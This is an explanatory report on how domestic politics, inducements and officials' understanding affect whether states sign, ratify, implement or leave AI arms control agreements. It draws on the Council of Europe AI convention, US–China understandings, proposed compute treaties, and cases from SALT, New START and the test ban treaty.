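# How domestic politics, inducements and officials' technical understanding affect state participation in AI arms control treaties

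## How a state joins, refuses or undermines an AI agreement

An AI arms control treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits the development, deployment or military use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Proposals range from a ban on training the most powerful models to a rule that a human must take part in decisions to use force. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and acceptance takes a series of decisions, most of them domestic and many made after negotiations end. Participation means signing, ratifying, carrying out and remaining in an agreement. A state can fall short at any of these steps by refusing openly, leaving the agreement unratified, or joining and then failing to carry out its obligations.

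Few binding agreements on AI exist, so most of what researchers know about participation comes from treaties on weapons (nuclear, chemical and biological), the environment and shipping. In all of these fields, particular people make the decisions. A president instructs the negotiators, a committee chair schedules a vote, and a licensing officer signs or withholds a permit. A gatekeeper is an official whose consent or signature a step requires. A vote is pivotal if it decides the outcome, given how the others vote.

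A single point of failure is one person, office or state whose decision alone can block, void or undermine an agreement. A foreign minister who declines to sign a treaty is not one if the head of government can sign it instead.

### The stages of participation

The process begins with a mandate, the instructions to a delegation on what to seek and what to refuse. A head of government or foreign minister usually issues it after ministries have argued over it. A single leader can end the process at this stage without publicly refusing, by sending no delegation or one with nothing to offer. Donald Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported in November 2026. American delegates bound by that position could hardly negotiate binding limits.

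Delegates then settle the wording and adopt a text, but adoption alone does not bind any state. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules on treaties, adopting a text at an international conference takes two-thirds of the states voting, unless the conference chooses another rule. Many arms control bodies work by consensus, so any participating state can block a text or hold out until the others delete the part it dislikes. One example is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the subject of a conference in November 2026.

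Next, a head of state, head of government, foreign minister or authorised envoy signs the treaty or declines to. The clearest example of what signing does is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.) The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis appears in Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mostly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing and need not change their laws at once, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires them to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

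Ratification is the domestic approval by which a state that has signed a treaty becomes bound by it. Legislatures decide whether to approve, and the thresholds vary; in the United States, a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting. The European Parliament consented to the AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A long administrative stage often precedes the vote. After signing in May 2026, North Macedonia still had to complete a pre-ratification analysis and align its national law, with ministries, experts and civil society groups taking part, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. A minister can stop ratification as surely as a hostile majority, and with less publicity,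 by never sending the treaty to parliament. After a favourable vote, the executive must still deposit the formal instrument of ratification.

A treaty enters into force, or becomes binding, usually once a set number or list of states has ratified it. Article 30 of the AI convention requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. This design is fairly robust because no particular state has to be among the five. If a treaty instead lists the states that must ratify, any one of them can prevent it from entering into force.

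A state implements an agreement through national laws, budgets and licences. Parties to the AI convention have unusual freedom in doing this because each chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures", and the EU pointed to its own AI Act. Each party must also name an oversight body with independence, powers, expertise and resources. A minister can weaken the obligation by undermining any of these four, for instance by appointing a loyalist or leaving technical posts empty, while the state remains formally in good standing.

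Verification is the collection and assessment of evidence on whether parties keep their obligations. Inspection, its most intrusive form, also depends on the head of the inspecting agency, the board that approves a visit, and the host official who issues the visa or lets inspectors in. The AI convention has no inspections, so nobody can insist on seeing a data centre. Each party reports on itself within two years of joining and periodically afterwards, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

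Withdrawal is the last stage and often the easiest. Any party may leave the Council of Europe's AI convention at any time, without giving a reason, by notifying the Council's Secretary General in writing. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends. In a state where the executive can send this notice alone, it can withdraw without parliament's consent, even if parliament had to approve joining.

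A party can also obstruct the AI convention less visibly, by staying in and withholding its consent. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so one government could keep the rules at their 2024 wording. Because AI changes so fast, that could do as much harm as a withdrawal. A single party can also keep out a state that took no part in drafting the convention, since such a state can join only with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

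### What existed in December 2026

The convention had not yet entered into force. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories (20 states and the EU) and one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May. The Council of Europe gives the same count and adds that the signatories include all members of the G7. France, Germany and Italy are not listed individually, so the claim presumably rests on the EU's signature.

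The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four still needed must come from member states. Fifteen member states have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, so entry into force does not depend on any one of them. If four ratifications meeting this condition had all arrived in December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

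Jimoh offers a procedural and a political explanation for the delay. Parliamentary votes and legal reviews take time. Entry into force would also start the work of a Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting of member governments that would interpret the convention and follow its implementation. It could not impose sanctions, but over time it might limit a government's freedom to write its own rules, and governments may be wary of that while competitors accept no similar limit. The EU could move first because it had already passed the AI Act and had little left to change.

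The convention would not be an arms control treaty even if it entered into force. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Most research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions, including one for most private-sector activity, to limit the convention's effect. Yet even though this AI treaty demands little, has no inspectors and lets parties leave freely, it had drawn only one ratification in just over two years.

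The United States and China, the two states that matter most for advanced AI, have taken a different route, through summits. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington for three days. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel may well prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it doesn't limit either country's AI.

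A second understanding followed on 19 November 2026, when Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen. It became public the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

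Bessent's words don't settle which military decisions the promise covers. In the same interview he spoke of "any military decisions", of "major military actions" and of any "major military operation". The first wording would require a human to approve each drone strike, while the other two would let a state automate thousands of small strikes and still keep the promise. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but that sentence doesn't mention military decisions.

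The November understanding has skipped nearly all of the stages above. It has no published text to sign, ratify or implement, and no check on compliance. One advantage is that no senator or committee chair could block it. But it depends on both Trump and Xi staying in charge, because a successor to either would inherit nothing in writing. Trump told Xi, as a compliment, that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

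In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution on AI that also called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

### Two proposals for stricter treaties

Two drafts written outside government suggest what a demanding treaty would contain. Both would control AI through compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI systems. Compute appeals to treaty drafters because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

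Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, With Annotations* alongside their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft treaty aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. States would ban AI training above a set amount of computation, put large collections of chips under monitoring, and restrict research that could undermine the ban by achieving the same results with less computation. The annotations explain the reasoning behind the articles and cite precedents in existing treaties.

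*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Development above a compute threshold would remain legal under strict oversight, with audits of the models and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

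Under a fixed prohibition, most of the argument takes place before signature, and afterwards officials mainly have to judge whether a training run exceeded the limit. The conditional treaty should be easier to ratify because governments give up less at the start, but it leaves the hardest decision for later. Someone at a safety institute must decide whether a particular model is too dangerous, when a lot of money and national prestige depend on the answer, so anyone who wanted to defeat the treaty could try to influence that person.

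### Refusal on the merits

A government can understand a proposed AI treaty well and still turn it down for good reasons, such as keeping a valuable lead over a rival. CBS News reported that after the September summit Trump said the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that he did not want to "open it up". If such a lead brings military or economic advantage, the leader gives up more than the follower under a treaty that stops both sides where they stand. In November, Bessent made a defensive version of this argument, saying that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best protection against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

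Doubts about verification also discourage states from joining. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a trained model is a file that somebody can copy, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are computing. A rule requiring human involvement in strikes is even harder to check, because a strike that an officer approved may leave the same traces as one that no officer saw. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. The rule would then have little effect, even if a human still authorised each strike.

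Where verification is weak, a careful government has to expect cheating, and the party that keeps its word pays for it. Simple algebra shows how these considerations combine. Let B be the value to a state of a treaty that both sides keep, C the loss it suffers if it complies and its rival cheats, and A the value of staying out and keeping its lead. If p is the probability that the rival complies, joining is the better choice only when

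p > (A + C) / (B + C)

If a state gains 10 (B) when its rival complies, loses 20 (C) when the rival cheats, and values the lead it would give up at 2 (A), it should join when it puts the chance of compliance above 73 per cent. If the lead is worth 6, that threshold rises to 87 per cent. If A exceeds B, no amount of trust or inspection is enough to justify joining. The numbers are invented, but the pattern explains how two honest officials with the same intelligence briefing can vote in opposite ways.

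The case for refusal has weaknesses. Nobody knows how large the lead is, and Trump himself went on to say that some people put it at two years. A lead can also shrink, and a state that expects to lose its advantage would get better terms by bargaining now. And if the danger is that developers lose control of their systems, being first doesn't protect a state. These are reasons to dispute the values an official assigns to A, B and C, but they don't show that the official is corrupt or ignorant. A small state with no AI industry may stay out simply because its few treaty lawyers have more urgent work.

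### What would tell the motives apart

An official who votes against an AI agreement may have been bribed, pressured or misinformed, or may simply disagree with it. The vote looks the same in each case, and the speech usually does too. Suppose that nine in ten honest sceptics cite weak verification, and that nine in ten bribed delegates also cite it because it is the most respectable objection available. Hearing that objection does not change the odds that a delegate was bribed rather than honestly sceptical. Evidence helps only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under the other.

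An inducement is any benefit, lawful or corrupt, offered to a state or a person to join, refuse or leave an agreement. Showing that an inducement changed an official's decision requires grounds to think that the official would have decided differently without it, not just evidence that the official received it. Companies and foreign governments naturally favour people who already agree with them, so an official who was paid may already have been sceptical of the agreement.

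Timing can help show whether an inducement changed an official's position. An official who opposed inspections across several treaties for ten years, and then opposes them for AI, held that view before any offer was made. There is more reason to suspect a payment or threat if an official reverses position within weeks of it, with no new technical finding or change in the treaty text. Comparing countries can help identify pressure from abroad. If several governments that depend on the same trading partner change position together while governments that don't depend on it keep theirs, pressure from that partner is a more likely cause than sudden agreement on the merits.

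Negotiators can also test an official's sincerity by changing the terms. An official whose real worry is verification should become less opposed when offered credible inspections. One who accepts the concession and immediately raises a new objection looks less sincere. This test can mislead, though, because, as the algebra above shows, an honest official who values the lead more than the treaty will refuse at any level of inspection.

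Misinformation is in principle the easiest cause of an official's position to detect. One can ask the official what the treaty requires, compare the answer with the text, correct any mistake and see whether the official's position changes. If it does not, the mistake was probably not the reason for it.

Public statements are poor evidence of why a state joins, refuses or undermines an agreement, because governments try to hide their internal disagreements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over limits on AI chips, but in November he played them down and said that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". An outsider who saw only the final policy could not tell who had been persuaded and who had been overruled. Records such as drafts, instructions to delegations, bank transfers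 and sworn testimony could settle such questions, but they tend to become public years later, if at all.

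## Winning domestic approval for a treaty

A leader who negotiates a treaty bargains with both a foreign government and the people at home who can reject the result. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. At the international level, negotiators look for a text that both delegations can sign. At the domestic level, legislators, ministries, the armed forces and interest groups decide whether to accept it, and they can rarely change the wording unless the other state agrees to reopen the talks. A state's win-set is the set of possible agreements that would win domestic approval, and two states can conclude a treaty only if their win-sets overlap.

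Putnam uses the example of the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Both governments were divided over these measures, and the officials who favoured them prevailed partly because the other country was offering something in return. A foreign concession can therefore enlarge a government's win-set, the range of agreements that would win approval at home.

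### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a limit on AI training, and every possible text is rated for strictness from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a ban on all large training runs). Each of the 100 senators has a ceiling, the strictest text he or she would accept. The most willing senator has a ceiling of 99, the next 98, and so on down to 0. If everyone votes, approval takes 67 votes, so the pivotal senator is the 67th most willing, whose ceiling is 33. The American win-set, the range of texts the Senate would approve, therefore runs from 0 to 33. China will accept nothing below 25, because a weaker limit would not reduce the American lead. The two governments can agree on any text from 25 to 33.

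An election then replaces ten senators whose ceilings were above 50 with ten who would accept nothing stricter than 5. The 67th most willing senator is now the one who used to be 77th, with a ceiling of 23. The American win-set shrinks to 0–23 and no longer overlaps with China's, even though the other 90 senators and the Chinese government have not changed their positions.

A treaty at 25 would now get 65 votes, two short of the number needed. To win those two, the president can offer the senators with ceilings of 24 and 23 a side payment, which is a benefit outside the subject of the treaty. If offsetting each point above a senator's ceiling takes one unit of benefit, these senators need 1 and 2 units, or 3 in total. A treaty at 30 would start with 60 votes, and the seven additional senators would need 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 units. Making the treaty five points stricter therefore raises the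 total benefit needed about ninefold.

The example leaves out senators who would reject a treaty for being too weak. It also treats the win-set only as an obstacle. A narrow win-set can help negotiators in talks with other countries, because they can turn down a demand by truthfully saying that the Senate would never accept it.

### Why doves pay more

In the example, the president has to compensate senators for a treaty they dislike. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, add that senators may also want compensation because they do not trust the president's judgement. They start from the old saying that only Nixon could go to China. A hawk (someone who puts a high value on military strength against rivals) can make peace without looking naive, while a dove, who would rather spend money at home, comes under suspicion. They argue that a dove can get the same treaty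 approved but has to give senators more in return.

In their model, everyone in the home state weighs military spending against other uses of the country's resources:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of resources that the home state spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g measures how hawkish the person is. The first term is what remains for everything else, and the second is the home state's share of whatever the two states are competing for. Each person's ideal level of spending is √(g × f) − f.

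An example with invented numbers shows where the mistrust comes from. The home state spends 12 per cent and the rival 4 per cent. A pivotal senator with g = 0.64 is content with 12 per cent but would accept 9.75 per cent if the rival cut its share to 2.25 per cent. A dovish president with g = 0.36 would like to spend 8 per cent even if the rival cut nothing. A treaty that sets home spending at 9.75 per cent therefore suits the president whether or not the rival complies, but suits the senator only if it does. The president has seen the intelligence on the rival and the senator has not. The president's proposal to cut gives the senator no evidence that the rival will comply, whereas the same proposal from a hawk would be good evidence, because a hawk would not make it otherwise.

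The senator then has to vote against some treaties that are in fact safe, because if approval were certain, a dovish president would propose the same cuts even when the rival was planning to cheat.

A better-informed legislator can resolve the problem. Members of the defence and foreign affairs committees often know more than their colleagues, and in the model one of them, the endorser, knows as much as the president about the rival. These specialists also tend to be more hawkish, which makes their approval convincing but also makes them reluctant to give it. A dovish president can therefore either settle for modest cuts that the endorser will support or offer inducements to win support for deeper ones.

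In the model, an endorsement can carry information even if it was bought. Suppose an endorser from the opposing party has g = 1 and also gains 0.10 from denying the president a victory. Under the formula above, she would support the 9.75 per cent treaty for a payment of about 0.015 if she knew the rival would comply, but she would want about 0.118, nearly eight times as much, if she knew it would cheat. Colleagues who see her accept a small payment can therefore conclude that the treaty is safe.

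This works only if colleagues can see the payment and have some idea what it should be, so a secret deal would not work. Kreps and colleagues also assume, in the proofs published with the article, that the payment doesn't benefit the pivotal legislator. That may not hold in practice, because a weapons programme that pleases one hawk tends to please others. If the payment does benefit the pivotal legislator, a president might be able to buy approval for an unsafe treaty outright.

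The proofs also show that a president who can offer inducements proposes the cuts that someone halfway between the president and the endorser in hawkishness would choose. A more dovish president therefore proposes deeper cuts and has to offer the endorser more to accept them. Kreps and colleagues call the extra inducement the ratification premium. They expect presidents to provide it as defence spending that the treaty does not cover, because an endorser who took a favour unrelated to defence would struggle to vouch credibly for the treaty's safety. This spending would make the total reduction in military effort smaller than the treaty's headline figures suggest.

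### Four arms control agreements

Kreps and colleagues tested the argument by comparing two pairs of nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia. In each pair, a Republican president signed one agreement and a Democrat signed the other. They chose pairs with similar terms and broadly similar international conditions. They drew on White House memos, interviews with former officials and published accounts.

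| Agreement | President | Main concessions to win support | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Nixon, Republican | Trident submarine, B-1 bomber and other defence spending, largely in line with his own plans | 88–2 |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter, Democrat | Defence budget increase of about 4 per cent | Withdrawn without a vote |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | G. W. Bush, Republican | Little of substance | No votes against |
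| New START (2010) | Obama, Democrat | About $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation | 71–26 |

Jimmy Carter spent much of 1979 looking for an influential senator to endorse the SALT II treaty. Henry Jackson, the leading Democratic hawk, compared it to appeasement. White House staff expected Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, to demand a "huge and well-publicized price" for his support, but he opposed the treaty altogether. That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat with a reputation for military expertise. Other senators found the treaty hard to understand ("It hurts your head," one said), so they intended to follow him. Nunn asked for real increases in defence spending of at least 4 to 5 per cent, while Carter had requested 3 per cent. Carter resisted in July, partly conceded in October and announced an increase of around 4 per cent in December. Two weeks later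 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty.

To win Senate approval for New START in 2010, Barack Obama mainly sought the support of Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate and a long-standing opponent of arms control. Officials communicated with Kyl at least thirty times between August 2009 and November 2010. Obama promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear weapons complex when he submitted the treaty in May, and added $4.1 billion after Republican gains in the November elections, for a ten-year total of roughly $85 billion. Kyl still opposed the treaty. Obama kept the funding offer open and won endorsements from another Republican senator, Bob Corker of Tennessee, and from former secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents. The Senate approved the treaty with six more votes than the required two-thirds of those voting,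 including the votes of about a third of the Republicans who took part.

The New START comparison is the more persuasive of the two because the Moscow Treaty resembled it closely and Bush gave up almost nothing to win approval. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, complained that the Moscow Treaty was flimsy and had no proper verification, yet Democrats voted for it because they preferred a weak treaty to none. By 2010, however, Russia had invaded Georgia, the parties in Congress were further apart, and New START contained a newly negotiated inspection system for senators to question. Any of these changes could have forced a Republican president to give up more too.

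The premium is also hard to measure because its size depends on what each president privately wanted, which researchers have to infer from memoirs and memos. Nixon made large concessions to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, but Kreps and colleagues count them as a small premium because Henry Kissinger later said that the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway. Obama also accepted that some modernisation was necessary.

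The longer record shows a similar pattern. Kreps and colleagues list fifteen US–Soviet and US–Russian arms control treaties and agreements since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, all of which won approval, and Democrats signed six, of which four won approval. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

Kyl's conduct shows a weakness in buying support. In the model, the treaty and the payment take effect together or not at all. In practice, Obama could not punish Kyl by cancelling the modernisation money, because he needed it to win over other Republicans, and Kyl could expect the spending to go ahead however he voted.

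### The Senate rejects the test ban

Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear test explosions, on 24 September 1996. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999. The treaty received 48 votes, 19 short of the 67 it needed, with 51 senators voting against it and one answering "present", according to USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). This was the first time in the nuclear age that the Senate had rejected an arms control agreement negotiated by a president, as Dannheisser (1999) noted in *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*.

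Clinton's being a Democrat cannot explain the defeat by itself, because the Senate was also Republican in April 1997, when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26. *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower 2008) compares the two campaigns. Clinton's officials had first assumed that the chemical weapons treaty would pass easily, but had to withdraw it in September 1996 after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, expressed reservations. For the second attempt, Clinton led the campaign himself and made concessions to Jesse Helms, the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, who was refusing to release the treaty for a vote. Richard Lugar, a Republican with a long record on arms control, lobbied undecided colleagues. Clinton also faced a deadline, because the convention was about to enter into force without the United States.

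None of this happened for the test ban. Helms kept the treaty in his committee and demanded that Clinton first submit other agreements to the Senate. Clinton did little to get the treaty released and never appointed a senior official to run the campaign. From the spring of 1999 Kyl, who would later oppose New START, quietly organised the opponents. Byron Dorgan, a Democrat who did not know about Kyl's effort, threatened to disrupt Senate business until Republicans scheduled a vote.

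In late September Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, unexpectedly agreed to a vote on the treaty, at short notice and with ten hours of debate. His timetable required unanimous consent, so any supporter of the treaty could have stopped it, but none did. The Democrats had demanded a vote so loudly that they found it hard to refuse one, and their leader, Tom Daschle, expected the treaty's popularity to win over moderate Republicans. On the day of the vote, senior members of both parties tried to postpone it, probably until 2001, but failed. Only four Republicans voted in favour. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* blamed misjudgements by the Democrats, the Republicans and the White House.

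These events are consistent with the ratification premium. Clinton made concessions to win approval of the chemical weapons treaty, and had Lugar to vouch for it. For the test ban he offered only late assurances about how he would carry it out, and Lugar declined to support it. But the model also allows for a president who decides that the concessions needed are too great and risks the vote without them, so it is consistent with either outcome. Two campaigns by one president are not enough to show that larger concessions would have won over another 19 senators.

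The senators' motives are no clearer. Bower mostly blames partisanship, noting that the vote came within a year of the Senate's failed attempt to remove Clinton from office. Many opponents also doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing or detect every test by other countries. Kreps and colleagues show that the two explanations are hard to separate even in principle, because in their model a senator who wants to deny the president a success votes the same way as a more hawkish senator who doesn't. Bower's paper relies on earlier published accounts, several of them by supporters of the treaty, who had reason to find the opposition insincere.

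Public opinion had little effect in either direction. The test ban was very popular but lost heavily in the Senate. In a Pew Research Center poll in December 2010, just before the vote on New START, 83 per cent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty. Senators risk little by voting against a treaty that few voters are following, so colleagues, committee chairs and party leaders have more influence over their votes.

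### Avoiding the two-thirds rule

An American president can bypass the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, which binds the country internationally without going through the Senate as a treaty. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own powers. For others, the president asks both houses of Congress for approval by simple majority, as Nixon did with the part of SALT I that capped missile numbers. The Senate approved it by 88 to 2 and the House by 329 to 7.

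The lower threshold makes a large difference in the worked example. After the election, the strictest text that could win 67 votes was 23. With 51 votes, the limit would be 39. Even if opponents used the filibuster, a Senate procedure that in effect requires 60 votes for most bills, the limit would be 30, still above China's minimum of 25. The president would need no side payments in the Senate, though the House would have to agree too. Kreps and colleagues expect polarisation to push Democratic presidents towards executive agreements, because they would have to concede more to win the votes for a treaty.

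When a president joins an agreement without the Senate's approval, a later president can leave it just as easily. Obama took the United States into the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Donald Trump took it out, Joe Biden rejoined on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in 2025. Trump also withdrew in 2018 from Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

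Senate approval does not prevent withdrawal either. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, both without asking permission from the Senate, which had approved the treaties by 88 to 2 and 93 to 5. Still, each treaty had lasted about thirty years. A president who needs 67 votes has to recruit supporters from the other party, and their support makes it politically harder for a successor from that party to withdraw. This could explain why the two treaties lasted so long, but a handful of prominent cases cannot establish it, particularly as presidents may choose the treaty route for agreements that already have wide support.

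Approval by ordinary majority has another advantage if Congress writes the obligations into domestic law. A new president could give notice of withdrawal from the agreement, but the limits on companies or agencies would stay in force until both houses voted to repeal them.

### Approval in one-party states

The research described so far concerns leaders who need the votes of an independent legislature. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, asks whether hawks still have the advantage when a leader faces no competitive elections. He studies rapprochement, the establishment of better working relations between rivals, which is broader than arms control but also requires a leader who wants an agreement and can get it accepted at home. Doves are more likely to want one, but hawks are better able to get it accepted because the public trusts them. Public trust matters less where voters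 cannot remove the leader, so Goldfien expects hawks to have the advantage in democracies and doves to have it in autocracies.

His two cases each pair a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove: Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Israel's prime minister Menachem Begin with Egypt's president Anwar Sadat. Because Begin was known as a hawk, his agreement to give up the Sinai peninsula persuaded Israelis that it must be necessary. Sadat had less need to persuade anyone. Several of his senior officials resigned during the talks, including more than one foreign minister, but he carried on, acting "as his own foreign minister". Gorbachev replaced the veteran Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko with an ally, which American officials read as a sign that he could deliver what he promised.

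Both cases ended in agreement, so they cannot show how often an autocratic dove tries to reach one and fails. Goldfien says the next step is to examine the full range of rivalries. Leaders who don't face elections can also still have opponents. Egyptian soldiers opposed to Sadat assassinated him in 1981, and senior Soviet officials attempted a coup against Gorbachev in 1991.

In one-party states such as China, the contest over a treaty takes place among ministries, the military and the party leadership. The win-set consists of the agreements acceptable to the top leader and to anyone the leader cannot safely overrule. Some autocrats answer to a circle of senior officials. Goldfien argues that these officials usually know as much about foreign affairs as the leader, and may even be the leader's source of information. A hawkish leader then has no special ability to reassure them, and a dovish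 leader has no credibility gap to close with inducements. But even a well-informed general may want compensation if the treaty would end his programme, much as the American Joint Chiefs did in 1972.

Outsiders can learn little about this bargaining from the formal vote. Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify treaties, but the leadership has normally made the decision beforehand. Opposition is more likely to delay a treaty than to defeat it in a vote. China signed the test ban treaty on the same day as the United States and has never ratified it. There is no roll call showing who objected, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay reflects internal resistance or a deliberate choice to wait for the United States to ratify first.

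The evidence on such systems is very limited. The two autocrats Goldfien studied ruled the Soviet Union and Egypt several decades ago, and researchers could use memoirs, archives and former officials as sources. They have nothing comparable for current Chinese decisions on AI, so claims about which ministry or commander could block an agreement are mostly informed guesswork.

### A US–China limit on AI training

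The theory of the ratification premium applies to a training limit if "dove" instead means a president who would slow American AI development even if China did not, for example out of fear that developers will lose control of their systems. Such a president gains from the limit whether or not China complies, so a sceptical senator cannot infer anything about Chinese compliance from the president's support. The most convincing endorser would be someone who wants to race ahead and would accept a limit only if China complied too.

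Trump would have this kind of credibility because he is known to oppose international regulation of AI and would not propose a training limit lightly. But in the model, a president can be so hawkish that no treaty is possible, because the most he would concede is less than the other side requires. Judging by his statements in the autumn of 2026, Trump is closer to that position than to one from which he might bargain.

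A president of one party might also negotiate a limit and leave a successor from the other party to win approval for it. George H. W. Bush, for example, signed the START II treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Senate approved both under Clinton, although the convention took two attempts. A dovish successor can point out that a hawk agreed to the terms. Carter gave up this advantage when he set aside the nearly finished agreement he had inherited from Nixon and Gerald Ford.

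An informed endorser may be harder to find for an AI treaty than for a missile treaty, because AI training is much harder to observe from outside. If nobody in Washington knows whether China would comply, a senator's endorsement reflects the senator's general outlook more than Chinese behaviour, and securing it through inducements provides less reassurance.

The spending offered to win senators' votes for an AI treaty could undermine the treaty itself, a problem that nuclear negotiators could largely avoid. Obama could fund new weapons facilities without breaking New START, because the treaty capped deployed warheads and Russia could check the number. On AI, the obvious offer to a hawkish senator would be government data centres, chip factories or military AI projects, but much of that capacity could also train the models that the treaty restricts. China might withdraw its consent if it saw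 such a package. Kreps and colleagues leave the other party's reaction out of their model, noting that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered. Money for conventional forces or for defences against cyberattack would be safer, since neither adds much training capacity.

More people would also expect something in return for supporting an AI treaty. Few interest groups take part in debates over nuclear arms control, which helps explain why a president could concentrate on one or two senators. Kreps and colleagues warn that their argument may not extend to subjects such as trade, where organised interests lobby legislators and supply them with information, so a president must offer inducements to more actors and has less of an advantage in knowledge. A cap on training would be more like a trade agreement in this respect, because it would directly affect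 some of the largest US companies.

Private ownership also weakens the case for an executive agreement. A president can order the armed forces to retire missiles because the government owns them, but private companies carry out most large AI training runs in the United States. Some existing powers, such as export controls on chips, cover part of that activity. A lasting cap with licences, data centre inspections and penalties would almost certainly need a new law, which requires majorities in both houses. The president would avoid the two-thirds vote in the Senate but would also have to win over the House of Representatives, which has its own committee chairs and leaders who decide what comes to a vote.

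## Company lobbying and campaign money

Companies that would lose business under an AI treaty can lawfully shape a state's position before any ratification vote. They can help elect legislators, make incumbents fear a well-funded challenger, and give officials information and draft text. Companies that want a treaty can do the same.

### How the money and the drafting work

In the United States, most of this election money passes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but some nonprofits can give to them without naming their own donors.

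Money probably has the most effect in primaries, where a party chooses its candidate, because turnout is low, many candidates are unknown, and voters can't go by party label. In a district that one party nearly always wins, the primary in effect decides who goes to Congress. In early 2026, a super PAC called American Mission helped three candidates who favour AI win crowded Republican primaries in Texas (The Texas Tribune, 2026). It paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting one of them, Chris Gober.

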